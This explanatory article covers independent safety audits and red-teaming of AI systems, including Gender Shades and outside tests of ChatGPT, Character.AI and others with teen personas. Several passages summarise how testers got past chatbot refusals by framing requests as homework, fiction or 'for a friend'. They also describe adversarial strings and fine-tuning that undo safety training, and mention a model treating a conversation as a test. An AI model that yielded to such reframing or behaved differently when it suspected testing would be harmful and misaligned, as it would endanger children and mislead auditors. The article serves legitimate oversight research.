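# Independent Audits and Critical Testing of Deployed AI Systems' Safety

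## What it means to check a safety claim independently

Companies that build artificial intelligence (AI) systems make public claims about how safe those systems are, such as that a chatbot will not help anyone build a weapon or that an image generator will not undress a real person. An independent safety audit is an attempt by people outside the company to find out whether such a claim is true. The practice borrows from financial auditing, product testing and penetration testing (breaking into computer systems with the owner's consent), and it is still new in AI. It was only a proposal in 2020, when *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* suggested giving outside auditors confidential access to developers' private information so that they could check claims about safety, security, privacy and fairness. Academics and journalists now test commercial products without permission, and British and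 American government institutes have tested some models before release. *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse*, published in September 2026 by the Federation of American Scientists, a US policy group, therefore overstates the problem when it describes AI safety claims as resting entirely on tests that companies run themselves or on vendors that companies pick. But outsiders who get more than a customer's access mostly get it because the company chose to give it.

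### One claim, and what it leaves open

A safety claim is a statement that a system will not cause a specified harm, or is protected against it, under specified conditions. For example, a developer might claim, "Our chatbot does not give minors instructions for self-harm." Nobody can test this claim until someone specifies the details it leaves out.

Before anyone can test a claim that a chatbot does not give minors harmful instructions, someone has to define "chatbot", "minors" and "instructions". The company may run a phone app, a website and a version that other firms build into homework helpers, each with its own filters and hidden system instructions, and it may change any of them at any time. If "minors" means only accounts whose owners gave an age under 18, the claim excludes a thirteen-year-old who typed a false birthday. If it means every child, the claim also depends on how well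 the age check works. A step-by-step method clearly counts as instructions, but the definition also has to settle whether to count a short story in which a character follows that method, or a refusal that gives way at the twentieth request. The rule has to be written down, and two graders reading the same answer have to reach the same verdict.

The remaining phrase, "does not", could mean "never" or "less often than some stated rate". A single counterexample disproves "never", and no amount of testing can establish it. A claim about a rate can be tested statistically. If the true failure rate is *p*, the chance of seeing no failures in *n* conversations is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, and setting that to 5% gives an upper limit on *p* of roughly 3/*n*. So 300 conversations without a failure support a claim of "less than 1%" with 95% confidence. A service that holds a million such conversations a month could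 still fail nearly 10,000 times a month. To support "less than once in 10,000", the tester needs about 30,000 conversations without a failure. Both results apply to actual use only if the test conversations resemble what real teenagers write.

*Assessing AI* (Bogen, 2025), a report for the Center for Democracy & Technology (CDT), a US non-profit, advises testers to decide what result would be worrying before they run the test. Testers who pick a threshold afterwards can make almost any result look fine. The report also advises them to disclose which version they examined. *Helping build shared standards for advanced AI*, from ChatGPT's developer OpenAI, gives a similar list of things to disclose: the system tested, the tools it could use, the methods for drawing out its abilities, the resources available and the checks on the results.

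### Why testing the model alone is not enough

An AI model is the trained network that turns text into more text. A deployed system is that model together with the software around it, in use by customers or by the developer's own staff. Much safety testing looks only at the model, and Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) argue in *AI safety is not a model property* that this is usually a mistake. Their main example is phishing, the fraudulent email that lures someone into opening a harmful link. The text of the email is ordinary, and the harmful content is on the linked web page, which the model never receives. The only way to make a model refuse to write all phishing emails is therefore to make it refuse to write emails at all. Because safety depends on context outside the model, most defences against misuse have to be outside it as well.

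The self-harm claim has the same structure. A nurse and a fourteen-year-old can type the same question about the safe limit of a common painkiller, and the model receives their words but not their ages. A company that relied on the model alone would have to refuse the nurse or answer the child. To do better, it needs an age signal, a filter, or staff who review accounts. Narayanan and Kapoor add that judging an account after hundreds of messages is much easier than judging one message as it arrives, which is a reason for a tester to examine the company's monitoring as well as the chatbot's replies.

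They say their argument is mainly about misuse, applies less strongly to accidents and bias, and has exceptions. Sexual images of children, for example, are harmful whatever anyone does with them, so training a model to refuse is the right remedy. Cullen O'Keefe replied in *AI safety is sometimes a model property* (2024), objecting to the blanket form of the thesis because some safety measures belong in the model and others in the system or its setting. The case of a child who writes "I am thirteen and I want to hurt myself" supports his objection, because the message includes the context and a model can and should respond well unaided. Model tests are still useful, but a good result from one cannot settle a safety claim. In *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety* (2025), McDermid, Jia and Habli point out that safety engineers in older fields traditionally judge a system in its context of use,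 including the road layout and speed limits for a self-driving car, whereas work on the most advanced AI models typically sets particular uses aside.

Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, extend the scope of the audit further, to the whole company. They worry about "abstraction errors", where an auditor is right about the part examined but wrong about the risk. An auditor might test the flagship app while a rented version runs without its filters. The company might add a memory feature a week after the test. A chatbot might refuse a request made in one conversation but answer it when a user spreads the pieces over several. Or the product might have strong safeguards, but thieves could copy the model from a poorly secured server and run it without them. For a claim about one chatbot and one kind of user, the deployed system is probably the right thing to audit.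 For "we develop AI safely", the audit has to cover the whole company, which makes it slower, more expensive and less likely to produce a clear answer.

### Five kinds of work that share a vocabulary

People use the terms for these activities loosely, and the same list of test messages can serve several purposes. The activities differ in the conclusions they can support about the self-harm claim.

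An *evaluation* is any measurement of what a system can do or tends to do. For example, a tester might send a thousand scripted messages from teenage accounts and count the bad answers. Deciding whether that count is low enough requires a separate judgment.

*Verification* means checking whether a specific statement is true. If a company reports that its chatbot failed in two of 10,000 conversations in the company's own test, a verifier checks that figure by rerunning the test or reading the logs. Even if the figure is accurate, the chatbot could still be dangerous if the test was too easy.

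An *audit* is a systematic check of claims or practices against stated criteria. It relies on evidence and ends with a reported conclusion. The criteria here might be the company's published policy on teenagers, or a law. The auditor would use evaluation and verification, and would probably also want to know who at the company acts when the filter misses something.

*Red-teaming* is deliberately trying to make a system fail, to find weaknesses before others exploit them. Testers try slang, role-play and persistence. One success disproves a claim that the system never gives a certain answer, but even many successes don't show much about how often an ordinary teenager would get that answer. Bogen separates two aims that organisations tend to confuse. Discovering unforeseen harms takes a broad mix of testers who choose their own methods, while measuring a particular safeguard takes specialists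 and perhaps a fixed protocol.

In *critical research*, researchers choose their own questions about a system's harms or a developer's claims, without the developer's commission or approval. A researcher might ask whether the chatbot leads distressed teenagers to talk less to their parents, which could happen even if the company is right that it never gives instructions. According to *Outsider Oversight* (2022), such work by academics, journalists and non-profits has been critical in exposing weaknesses in AI systems, though it is not conventionally called auditing.

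### Who does the testing, and who hired them

The developer knows its system best and has the most to lose from a bad result. A contractor brings an outside perspective, but the developer pays for the work. An outsider with no contract can ask any question and publish any finding, but usually has no more access than a customer.

The labels for these arrangements are used inconsistently. *Addressing the regulatory gap* (2024) calls them first-, second- and third-party audits, and reserves "third-party" for organisations with no contract with the developer. *Outsider Oversight* defines a second-party audit as one done by a customer or someone the customer hires, such as a school district checking the chatbot it bought. Brundage and colleagues apply "third-party" to firms that the developer itself engages, as does *Third-Party Assessments* (2025) from the Frontier Model Forum, the developers'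 own industry body. CDT's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (September 2026) uses the term for audits of single uses, private certifiers, government approval before release, and outsiders placed inside AI companies. The broad sense now prevails, in which a third party is anyone who neither builds nor buys the system under test. Readers therefore can't judge a tester's independence from the phrase "tested by a third party" unless they also know who paid for the test, what ties the tester has to the developer, and what their contract says.

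Bogen's questions clarify the difference better than the labels do. Did the developer decide which systems the tester could examine, which questions the tester could ask, or whether the findings were published? The outsider's role also matters. The Frontier Model Forum lists three: confirming the developer's own tests, testing the same claims by other methods, and supplying expertise or staff that the developer lacks. The Forum says the last role is less about evaluating safety claims than about designing specialised tests or adding capacity in busy periods. A company can truthfully report this kind of outside involvement even if nobody outside has checked its conclusion.

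Narayanan and Kapoor see a reason for outsiders to do some of the red-teaming. A company gains from finding a bad answer that it can train away, but it is better off not knowing whether criminals can use its product in ways no training will prevent.

### What each kind of access lets a tester learn

The standard account of access comes from Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*. A tester with *black-box access* can only send inputs and read outputs, which for the self-harm claim means opening accounts, typing messages and reading replies. This is the weakest access to a working system. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) treats it as the minimum for any informative audit, because it yields concrete evidence about the actual system and because repeating a question is easy. Black-box tests can find failures, but without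 further assumptions, no finite number of queries can guarantee that none remain. The tester also cannot tell whether a refusal came from the model or a filter, and a developer who knows the test questions can patch those answers and leave the flaw in place.

The next step is *raw reasoning text*, the intermediate working that many models write out before they answer and that companies often hide from customers. Brundage and colleagues class it as grey-box access, meaning a partial view of the model's internals. In the example, the text might show that the model had worked out that the user was a child and answered anyway, or that it had taken the conversation for a test, which would make its good behaviour weaker evidence of safety. The text is only a clue. Casper and colleagues had already warned that the justifications language models give for their answers tend not to match the reasoning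 that produced them.

With *white-box access*, the tester can inspect the model's weights, which are the numbers set during training, and its activations, which are the values the network computes while processing a particular message.

- The tester can compute which small changes to a message push the model hardest towards a bad answer. This is far more efficient than guessing, and it turns up strings of gibberish that no human would think to try.
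- The tester can train the model a little further. Safety training can come almost entirely undone after a small number of harmful examples, so this shows whether the model has lost a dangerous ability or merely stopped displaying it.
- The tester can look for what the model represents. Casper and colleagues imagine checking whether a chatbot panders to users' politics. If no classifier could tell from the model's internals whether a user had come across as liberal or conservative, that would be stronger evidence against pandering than any stack of transcripts.

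The last test applies in reverse to the self-harm claim. If the company says that its model takes extra care with children, but nothing inside the model distinguishes children from adults, the claim is doubtful. These methods are imperfect, and nobody has yet scaled a thorough analysis of this sort to a large model. Developers also fear leaks. To prevent them, Casper and colleagues suggest measures such as secure rooms on the company's premises, or software that lets a tester run any analysis without being able to copy the weights.

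*Documents, logs and staff interviews* can reveal things that examining the model cannot. Casper and colleagues call access to the written material outside-the-box access, and they include source code, training data and the results of internal tests. Brundage and colleagues add decision records, incident reports and conversations with employees. From these, the tester could learn that the company's own staff found the failure in March and released the product in April, or that nobody follows the written rule about alerting a human reviewer. This access complements the other kinds but does not replace them, because a tester who cannot query the system cannot run any of the attacks.

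### How much confidence an audit can support

Brundage and colleagues turn these differences into a scale of four AI Assurance Levels (AALs). The level indicates how sure an auditor can be of a conclusion, not how safe the company is, so an audit could establish with high assurance that the safeguards are very poor. The levels differ mainly in how much the reader must take on trust.

| Level | Time and access | What the reader takes on trust | Feasibility, as judged in January 2026 | Rough cost |
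|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months; queries to several versions, reasoning text, a few internal documents | The company's own statements, largely at face value | Achievable; the peak of current practice | $300,000–600,000 |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months at least; partial view of the internals, safety documents, sample logs, interviews across departments | That the sampled areas are typical and the company is not actively deceiving the auditor | Early to mid-2026, with investment | $1 million or more |
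| AAL-3, high | Several years; white-box access, continuous monitoring, authority to examine anything | That the monitoring works and at least one auditor is honest and competent | Not yet feasible; perhaps early 2027 | Several million dollars a year |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; tamper-evident records, hardware checks, unannounced inspections | That nobody has invented a wholly new way to cheat, and that long-used cryptography holds | Not yet feasible; perhaps late 2027 | Several million dollars a year |

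For the chatbot, an AAL-1 auditor could report that the version the company supplied gave no instructions for self-harm in three weeks of testing. An AAL-2 auditor would also check that teenagers are using that same version, rerun some of the company's own tests, and ask staff whether they followed the release rules in practice. Only an AAL-4 auditor could rule out that the company had deliberately staged what the auditor saw. Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for all developers of the most advanced systems and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading ones.

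The scale is a proposal, and its lists of what each level would catch rest largely on analogy with finance and arms control. Its lead author, a former policy chief at OpenAI, runs AVERI, a non-profit that campaigns for such audits. Fortune (2026) reported AVERI's launch alongside the paper. Several co-authors work for organisations whose main work is testing AI systems. They have an interest in more auditing, but no obvious interest in placing the best existing work at the lowest level, where the auditor mostly believes what the company says.

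AEF-1, a less ambitious standard from the AI Evaluator Forum, is a voluntary checklist that outside testers can use to show they meet a baseline of independence, access and transparency. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) notes that AEF-1 covers access to systems, data and documentation but does not require access to the source code, the development process or the people who built the system. The paper also finds that none of the schemes it reviews, including the AALs, has auditors check whether the company's staff understand the system they are vouching for.

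## Gender Shades: a public audit that named the companies

In April and May 2017, Joy Buolamwini, a graduate student at the MIT Media Lab, and Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist, tested three commercial products that classify a person's sex from a photograph of their face. They did not ask the companies' permission. *Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018) reported that two of the products misclassified about a third of darker-skinned women and almost no lighter-skinned men, and it named the companies that made the products. The study became the model for later public audits of AI.

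The products came from Microsoft, IBM and Face++, a service of the Chinese company Megvii. Each company sold access to its software through an API, which let a customer's program send a photograph and get back an answer. The auditors used the APIs as any app developer would, so they had black-box access and didn't need to negotiate for more. Buolamwini and Gebru chose Microsoft and IBM for their market share, and Face++ because earlier research had found that face recognition systems from Western and Asian countries tend to do better on their own populations. Gebru was working at Microsoft Research by the time the paper appeared, which gave her a tie to one of the audited companies, but the pair published Microsoft's failures along with the others'.

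The auditors tested something a buyer would probably take for granted, that the product works about as well on one customer's face as on another's. The companies had made no explicit safety claim to check. None of them published accuracy figures for this feature on existing tests, and the Face++ terms of use disclaimed any warranty of accuracy.

### Why the auditors built their own set of faces

Researchers usually tested face software on public collections of photographs that were demographically unbalanced. One widely used set of celebrity faces was an estimated 77.5% male and 83.5% white, so one recognition system's 97.35% accuracy on it was weak evidence of how well the system worked on other people. Buolamwini and Gebru examined two newer sets and found that 79.6% of the people in one and 86.2% in the other had lighter skin. Darker-skinned women made up 4.4% of the first set, or about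 22 of 500 people.

They therefore collected official portraits of 1,270 members of parliament from Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden. Parliamentarians are public figures, and their governments post the photographs under permissive licences. The six countries rank high for the share of women in parliament, and their populations' skin colours lie towards opposite ends of the human range. In the resulting Pilot Parliaments Benchmark, 21.3% were darker-skinned women, 25.0% darker-skinned men, 23.3% lighter-skinned women and 30.3% lighter-skinned men.

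The auditors sorted people by skin type because racial categories vary by country and each covers many shades. A dermatologist gave every face one of the six types on the Fitzpatrick scale, which doctors use to judge the risk of skin cancer. Types I to III counted as lighter and IV to VI as darker. The products labelled faces only "male" or "female", so the auditors did the same, using names, titles and appearance. The audit therefore could not show how the products performed on people who fit neither label.

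### What the average concealed

| Product, spring 2017 | All faces | Darker-skinned women | Darker-skinned men | Lighter-skinned women | Lighter-skinned men |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 6.3% wrong | 20.8% | 6.0% | 1.7% | 0.0% |
| Face++ | 10.0% | 34.5% | 0.7% | 6.0% | 0.8% |
| IBM | 12.1% | 34.7% | 12.0% | 7.1% | 0.3% |

Darker-skinned women made up about a fifth of the faces in this benchmark but accounted for between 61% and 72% of the errors. A company could truthfully have advertised its overall accuracy of 88% to 94% without revealing this disparity. Splitting the results by skin type alone would also have been misleading, because Face++ misclassified 16.5% of darker-skinned people but was nearly perfect on darker-skinned men. Buolamwini (2019), in *Written Testimony of Joy Buolamwini*, told the US Congress that error rates reached 47% for the women with the darkest skin,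 on a task where random guessing would be wrong 50% of the time.

Differences in photo quality are unlikely to explain the whole gap. The portraits from Rwanda and Senegal varied more in pose and lighting, so Buolamwini and Gebru repeated the analysis on South Africa alone, where the images were sharp and consistent and the parliament included people of both lighter and darker skin. Microsoft's system misclassified 23.8% of the darker-skinned women there and made no errors on the other groups, though the sample included only about 27 lighter-skinned women. The auditors did not conclude that skin colour itself caused the errors. Darker skin may go together with face shapes or styles of dress and hair that were rare in the companies' training data.

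### The retest

Buolamwini and Gebru told the companies about their results before making them public, a practice they borrowed from computer security. On 19 December 2017 they sent the three companies the paper with the company names removed. The New York Times reported the results, including the names, on 9 February 2018. IBM released a new version in 66 days, Microsoft in 189 and Face++ in 190.

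In August 2018 Deborah Raji and Buolamwini reran the benchmark on the three products and added Amazon, whose Rekognition service police were using, and Kairos, a small face recognition firm. They published the comparison in *Actionable Auditing* (Raji and Buolamwini, 2019).

| Company | Named in 2018? | Darker-skinned women, May 2017 | Darker-skinned women, August 2018 | Lighter-skinned men, August 2018 |
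|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | Yes | 20.8% wrong | 1.5% | 0.0% |
| Face++ | Yes | 34.5% | 4.1% | 0.5% |
| IBM | Yes | 34.7% | 17.0% | 0.3% |
| Kairos | No | not tested | 22.5% | 0.0% |
| Amazon | No | not tested | 31.4% | 0.0% |

Overall error at the three named companies fell by 5.7 to 8.3 percentage points, so they had made their products fairer without worsening results for everyone else. Raji and Buolamwini concluded that the audit had improved the products it targeted much more than those it left out.

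The figures support part of that. The named products improved a great deal within months, and IBM and Microsoft both cited the audit when they announced their new versions. The gains were largest for the group the audit focused on. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because the products already made almost no errors on lighter-skinned men. Still, it's reasonable to believe the audit prompted the fixes.

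It is harder to say whether public naming prompted these improvements. All three companies received a private warning and then a public one, so the two effects can't be separated. IBM's case suggests that the private warning mattered, or at least the fear of what would follow it, because Buolamwini already had IBM's updated results when she presented the paper on 24 February, two weeks after the newspaper story. The comparison with Amazon and Kairos doesn't settle the question either, because nobody measured those two in 2017 and so nobody knows how fast they were improving. The comparison also covers only five companies, which were not randomly assigned to the groups, and Kairos had followed the first audit closely enough to respond to it in public.

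The companies may also have improved their scores on the benchmark without improving their products more generally. Raji and Buolamwini had not given the benchmark to any company, but the published paper contained enough detail for a company to rebuild it from the parliaments' websites. They called for a retest on different faces.

To improve accuracy, IBM assembled a dataset called Diversity in Faces from photographs on the image-sharing site Flickr, whose users had never agreed to have their photos used to train face recognition. Raji, Gebru and colleagues (2020) later warned that audits like Gender Shades can harm the people they are meant to protect.

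### Amazon's objections

Amazon had the worst score in the retest. A day after publication, Matt Wood, who ran artificial intelligence at the company's cloud division, Amazon Web Services (AWS), called the research misleading in AWS's *Thoughts on Recent Research Paper and Associated Article on Amazon Rekognition*. Some of his points were good.

Wood's main complaint was that the auditors had tested the wrong thing. Guessing someone's sex is facial analysis. Police use facial recognition, which compares two faces to decide whether they belong to the same person, and at Amazon the two ran on different technology trained on different data. The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a think tank, made the same complaint about the press coverage in its *Note to Press* (2019). Buolamwini replied, in remarks quoted in Inquirer Technology's *Researchers say Amazon face-detection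 technology shows bias*, that a company with one biased face product probably has others, and that police can use a guess about sex to narrow a search. A group of researchers supported her in an open letter. According to Biometric Update's *Group of researchers calls for Amazon to stop selling biometric Rekognition*, the signatories included Yoshua Bengio, an AI pioneer, and Anima Anandkumar, a former principal scientist at AWS. Amazon was right that the audit had not measured recognition, but it had written as if this settled whether its recognition product was biased, when the question was still open.

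The second objection concerned confidence thresholds. Rekognition attaches a confidence score to each answer, and Amazon told police to act only on matches scoring at least 99%. The auditors had not said what threshold they used. The choice can greatly change the results. IBM reported an error rate of 3.46% for darker-skinned women on its own copy of the benchmark, where Raji and Buolamwini had measured 16.97%, because IBM counted only answers above 99% confidence. But in the 2017 test, IBM's scores had been close to 1 for lighter-skinned people and as low as about 0.75 for darker-skinned women. A strict threshold would therefore discard more answers about darker-skinned women than about anyone else, so the product would still serve them worst even though the error rate fell.

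Buolamwini replied that software can be confidently wrong and that customers often leave the default settings alone. An example soon came from the sheriff's office in Washington County, Oregon, which used Rekognition and told reporters that it neither set nor used a threshold, as Biometric Update reported in *Buolamwini responds to Amazon as police admit facial recognition recommendations not followed*. The office later added that it treated matches only as leads and that officers made the decisions. Amazon could not easily blame the office for ignoring thresholds, because it had worked with the office on a system that listed the closest matches however low their scores, according to *About-Face*, from the watchdog group Project On Government Oversight (POGO).

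Wood's third objection was that the test was out of date, since Amazon had released a much improved version in November 2018. This was true, and the audit is evidence only about the version Amazon was selling in August. Buolamwini asked how many customers had switched to the new one, because old versions can stay in use for years.

Wood also cited Amazon's own tests. The company had found no significant difference in how accurately the new version guessed sex on more than 12,000 images across six ethnic groups. It had also found no false matches at 99% confidence when it compared parliamentary portraits with a million other photographs. Buolamwini objected that nobody could judge the result without details of the test images. Sorting by ethnicity also does not show how many of the people had dark skin, which is why Buolamwini and Gebru had used skin type. Amazon said that it could not reproduce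 the auditors' results and that the auditors had not accepted its offers to collaborate.

### What NIST found, and what the companies did

In December 2019, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US government's measurement laboratory, published a study of face recognition software. *Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 3* (Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka, 2019) examined 189 algorithms from 99 developers, using more than 18 million images. One task was to decide whether two photographs show the same person. According to NIST's summary, false positives, in which the software matches two different people, were often 10 to 100 times more common for Asian and African American faces than for white faces, depending on the algorithm. African American women often had the highest rates. In a police search, such an error can put an innocent person on a list of suspects.

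Buolamwini called the report a comprehensive rebuttal of the claim that bias was no longer a problem. ITIF's *The Critics Were Wrong* drew the opposite lesson from the same data, noting that at one setting, seven of the best algorithms had equal false-positive rates for white men, black men, Asian men and white women. Both readings are accurate. The products differed so much that an industry average is of little use to a police department choosing one, and NIST could not supply the figure for Rekognition, which Amazon had said in January could not be downloaded for testing outside its own cloud.

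In June 2020, during protests against racism across the United States, IBM left the facial recognition market. Amazon suspended police use of Rekognition for at least a year, and Microsoft said it would not sell the technology to police until Congress regulated it. No law required these decisions. The protests were the immediate cause, but the audit had given campaigners their evidence. Civil rights groups, Amazon shareholders and Kamala Harris, then a senator, had all cited the audit in letters about police use of the technology.

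Amazon indefinitely extended its suspension of police use of Rekognition in 2021, but other customers could still buy it. Microsoft announced in 2022 that it would retire the feature Buolamwini and Gebru had tested, which guessed a person's sex. Fixes to one feature did not carry over to the others. VentureBeat's *Bias persists in face detection systems from Amazon, Microsoft, and Google* reported that University of Maryland researchers had found bias in a simpler task, detecting whether a photograph contains a face. *Gender Shades* and its follow-up had left undetected faces out of their error rates or had not measured them separately, so a product could have failed to detect faces without its score getting worse.

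For face recognition, an ongoing government test now does much of what the two audits each did once. NIST's *FRTE Demographics*, a web page that is updated over time and whose main table dates from March 2025, lists how each algorithm's false matches and missed matches vary by age, sex and race. A buyer can look up a product there if its maker has given NIST a version to test.

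## Testing chatbots and image tools from an ordinary user's account

Buolamwini and Gebru could score a face classifier because every photograph in their benchmark had a known right answer. A chatbot's reply to a distressed teenager is harder to score because it has no set right answer, can differ each time, and depends on what the user wrote earlier. Some outsiders with only a customer's access test chatbots by posing as invented characters, and others send a fixed list of questions many times. When a product posts its output publicly, as the image tool Grok did on the social network X, outsiders can sample what real users made with it. Most disputes between testers and companies are about how often a product fails for real users, which is hard to learn from a customer's account.

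### Three invented teenagers

In 2025 the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a campaign group, opened free ChatGPT accounts for three invented American 13-year-olds and published the results that year in *Fake Friend*. Bridget was depressed, Sophie was fixated on losing weight, and Brad wanted to impress his friends with drink and drugs. CCDH wrote 20 prompts for each character and allowed up to two hours to work through them. When ChatGPT refused, the testers said the request was "for a friend" or "for a presentation". They also used ChatGPT's suggestions for what to ask next.

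Of the 60 prompts, 45 produced a harmful answer. Bridget's account received advice on "safe" self-harm within two minutes and suicide notes after 72 minutes. OpenAI's terms required parental consent for anyone under 18, but nobody asked the testers for it.

CCDH then sent each prompt 20 times through OpenAI's API. Its staff labelled the 1,200 responses by hand, a second person checked the labels, and a third helped settle disagreements. A response counted as harmful if it could lead to injury or unsafe behaviour, even if it came with a warning. By that rule, 638 responses, or 53%, were harmful. The rate was 66% for prompts about eating disorders, 50% for drugs and alcohol, and 44% for suicide and self-harm.

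The 53% figure is less reliable than it looks, because the 1,200 responses came from only 60 prompts. Just 36 of those prompts ever produced a harmful answer, and they account for all 638, an average of nearly 18 in 20 tries. The repetition therefore showed mainly that ChatGPT was consistent, and the percentage depends on which 60 questions CCDH wrote. Even if the questions had been a random sample of what such teenagers ask, which they were not, the margin of error would be at least 11 percentage points either way, compared with less than three for 1,200 separate questions. The questions also varied widely, from some a school nurse would readily answer, such as whether picking at skin slows healing, to others that have no acceptable answer for a child.

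The API test also provides little evidence about children in particular, because CCDH describes no step that told the API the user's age. More prompts failed on the accounts, which did include an age, than through the API (45 against 36). CCDH suspected that hidden instructions in the app made ChatGPT more compliant. But the account tests also included earlier conversation before each question and a tester who pushed back, so the cause is unclear. The account transcripts are better evidence on whether ChatGPT protects teenagers, although that test was smaller.

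According to PBS's *Study says ChatGPT giving teens dangerous advice on drugs, alcohol and suicide*, OpenAI replied that it trains ChatGPT to encourage people who mention self-harm to contact professionals or people they trust. ChatGPT often did so in the test, but it could give a crisis hotline and harmful content in the same conversation.

### Retests, and the companies' replies

CCDH tested again after OpenAI replaced the tested model with GPT-5 in August 2025. According to slides from Better Internet for Kids (2026), a European Union child-safety programme, 53% of GPT-5's responses were harmful, compared with 43% of its predecessor's. The test used 120 prompts, so the gap is about 11 responses and could easily be chance. GPT-5 also invited the user to follow up in 99% of responses, compared with 9% for the older model, a difference too large to be chance.

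In August 2026 OpenAI launched ChatGPT for Teens, promising stronger protections and notifications to parents about dangerous chats. *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment* (2026), from the Youth AI Safety Institute at the family media group Common Sense Media, covered more than 4,000 prompts sent before and after the launch. The chatbot kept refusing sexual roleplay, but explicit talk of suicidal thoughts, self-harm or disordered eating triggered no alerts on more than a dozen accounts linked to a parent's. Tech Times UK reported the overall count of alerts in *ChatGPT's Teen Safety Test Triggered Just Two Parent Alerts Across 450 Prompts* (2026).

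OpenAI disputed this, saying the testing did not reflect how its teen safeguards work. It also defended its process for linking accounts, according to Bot Mutiny's *Common Sense Rates ChatGPT for Teens an Unacceptable Risk* (2026). A second test offers a partial check on that reply. In November CCDH, by then renamed the Center for Countering Digital Harm, published *Safety Not Found*. Its testers set up 13-year-olds' accounts in Britain, Ireland, the United States and Canada and linked each to an adult's account in the same region. Tech Times UK's *ChatGPT Generated a Zero-Calorie Meal Plan* (2026) reports that the Irish parent got two alerts, the British parent one, and the other two none. All three concerned suicide and self-harm, and none concerned eating disorders or drugs.

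Two groups, working separately, found that alerts rarely arrive. An earlier Common Sense Media test had found that alerts frequently came more than 24 hours late. OpenAI could still argue that a new account sending one alarming question after another doesn't look like a real child, and that its system was right to treat it differently. Outsiders can't rule that out, but OpenAI could by publishing how often real conversations of this kind lead to an alert and how quickly.

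In the same CCDH test, ChatGPT gave harmful answers to 41% of 120 initial prompts. The testers then retried the rest, disguising the requests as homework or fiction, and the total rose to 82%. The disguises therefore worked on roughly 49 of the 71 prompts that had first received safe answers. The lower figure represents a teenager who asks once, and the higher figure one who keeps trying. The drop from 53% in 2025 to 41% isn't evidence of improvement, because CCDH had changed its method.

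The other common reply from companies is that they have fixed the problem since the test. Engadget's *Most AI chatbots will help users plan violent attacks, study finds* describes a late-2025 test in which CCDH and CNN had testers pose as 13-year-old boys planning violence, in 18 scenarios with ten chatbots. Eight of the ten helped in more than half of responses. According to ASIS International, Perplexity helped every time, Meta AI helped 97% of the time, and Anthropic's Claude discouraged the user in 76% of responses. OpenAI called the method "flawed and misleading" and said it had updated its models, according to Peq42's *AI chatbots help teen users plan shootings in new investigation*.

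There is decent evidence that newer models respond better, at least to users in a mental-health crisis. Transluce, a non-profit that studies AI behaviour, simulated more than 50,000 conversations between users in crisis and 77 model variants in an evaluation published in August 2026. Newer models did much better when the crisis was obvious, but they still struggled with creative writing and roleplay about suicide. CCDH's testers used this weakness to get a goodbye note to parents by calling it a "fiction exercise for homework".

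Transluce also addressed the complaint about unrealistic prompts by building its simulated users from anonymised patterns in real chats, according to *AI safety gaps* (Fried and Mills, 2026). OpenAI and Anthropic supplied the patterns after scanning a week of their users' chats. They also gave Transluce special access to compare the API with the consumer apps. Testers with ordinary accounts get neither the patterns nor this access, so a company that calls their prompts unrepresentative has the data they would need to improve them.

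### Fifty hours on Character.AI

Character.AI lets people chat with invented characters, many of them made by other users. ParentsTogether Action (2025), a US parents' group, and the campaign group Heat Initiative tested it from accounts registered to children. Adult testers talked with 50 characters for 50 hours and logged 669 harmful interactions, about one every four and a half minutes. Digital Watch's *Experts warn of sexual and drug risks to kids from AI chatbots* reports that the testers posed as children aged 12 to 15 and that nearly 300 of the interactions involved sexual exploitation. Characters often claimed to be real people.

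These were open conversations, so nobody can rerun them exactly. The total doesn't show what share of the characters' messages were harmful, and the testers chose which characters to talk to and where to take the conversation, so one harmful interaction every few minutes doesn't represent an average child's experience. But a platform that admits children implicitly claims that an adult character won't pursue them romantically, and a handful of transcripts is enough to disprove that. The open conversations also revealed grooming, which a list of prompts would probably miss because it develops over many messages.

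Character.AI announced in October 2025 that it would end open-ended chat for users under 18. The test probably contributed little to that decision, because the company already faced lawsuits, including one from the mother of a 14-year-old who had killed himself, and the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, had ordered it and six other companies to hand over information about chatbots and children. In October 2026 Character.AI announced its bankruptcy. Brinsa's *Kids' Chatbot Secrets Now Have a Starting Bid* reports that one document in the bankruptcy case quotes a character telling a tester who posed as a 12-year-old that "no one can see us". An early bidder offered $10 million for a package that included users' chat histories. In December the company announced that a bid of more than $32 million had won the auction, subject to court approval, and that the buyer would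 not receive the accounts or data of users under 18.

### One question, a hundred times

*Evaluation of Alignment Between Large Language Models and Expert Clinicians in Suicide Risk Assessment* (2025) is a study led by Ryan McBain of the RAND Corporation, a policy research institute. Thirteen clinical experts, rather than the testers, graded the risk of 30 questions about suicide on a five-step scale from very low to very high. A question about suicide statistics falls near the bottom of the scale, and one about how to carry out a suicide falls near the top. The team then asked ChatGPT, Claude and Google's Gemini every question 100 times each and recorded which of the 9,000 responses answered directly. A good chatbot answers the low-risk questions and declines the dangerous ones, so a direct answer is not necessarily a harmful one.

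The chatbots did well at the extremes. ChatGPT and Claude answered every very-low-risk question directly, and neither they nor Gemini ever answered a very-high-risk one. The chatbots did not meaningfully distinguish between the risk levels in between, and the odds of a direct answer to a high-risk question were not statistically different from the odds for a very-low-risk one. Claude's odds of answering directly were twice ChatGPT's, while Gemini's were about a tenth of ChatGPT's, so Gemini users were less likely to get either a dangerous answer or a useful one.

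*Are artificial intelligence chatbots safe for suicide risk assessment?*, a 2026 review, treats this as the most rigorous study of its kind so far. The study's design improves on CCDH's in two ways. People with no stake in the result set the criterion, and "did it answer directly?" leaves a grader less room for judgment than "could this lead to unsafe behaviour?" But like CCDH's test, it has a small sample, with 30 questions spread over five levels and so only a few at each. It also used single questions, with no age and no earlier conversation, on models that are now well out of date (GPT-4o mini, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro).

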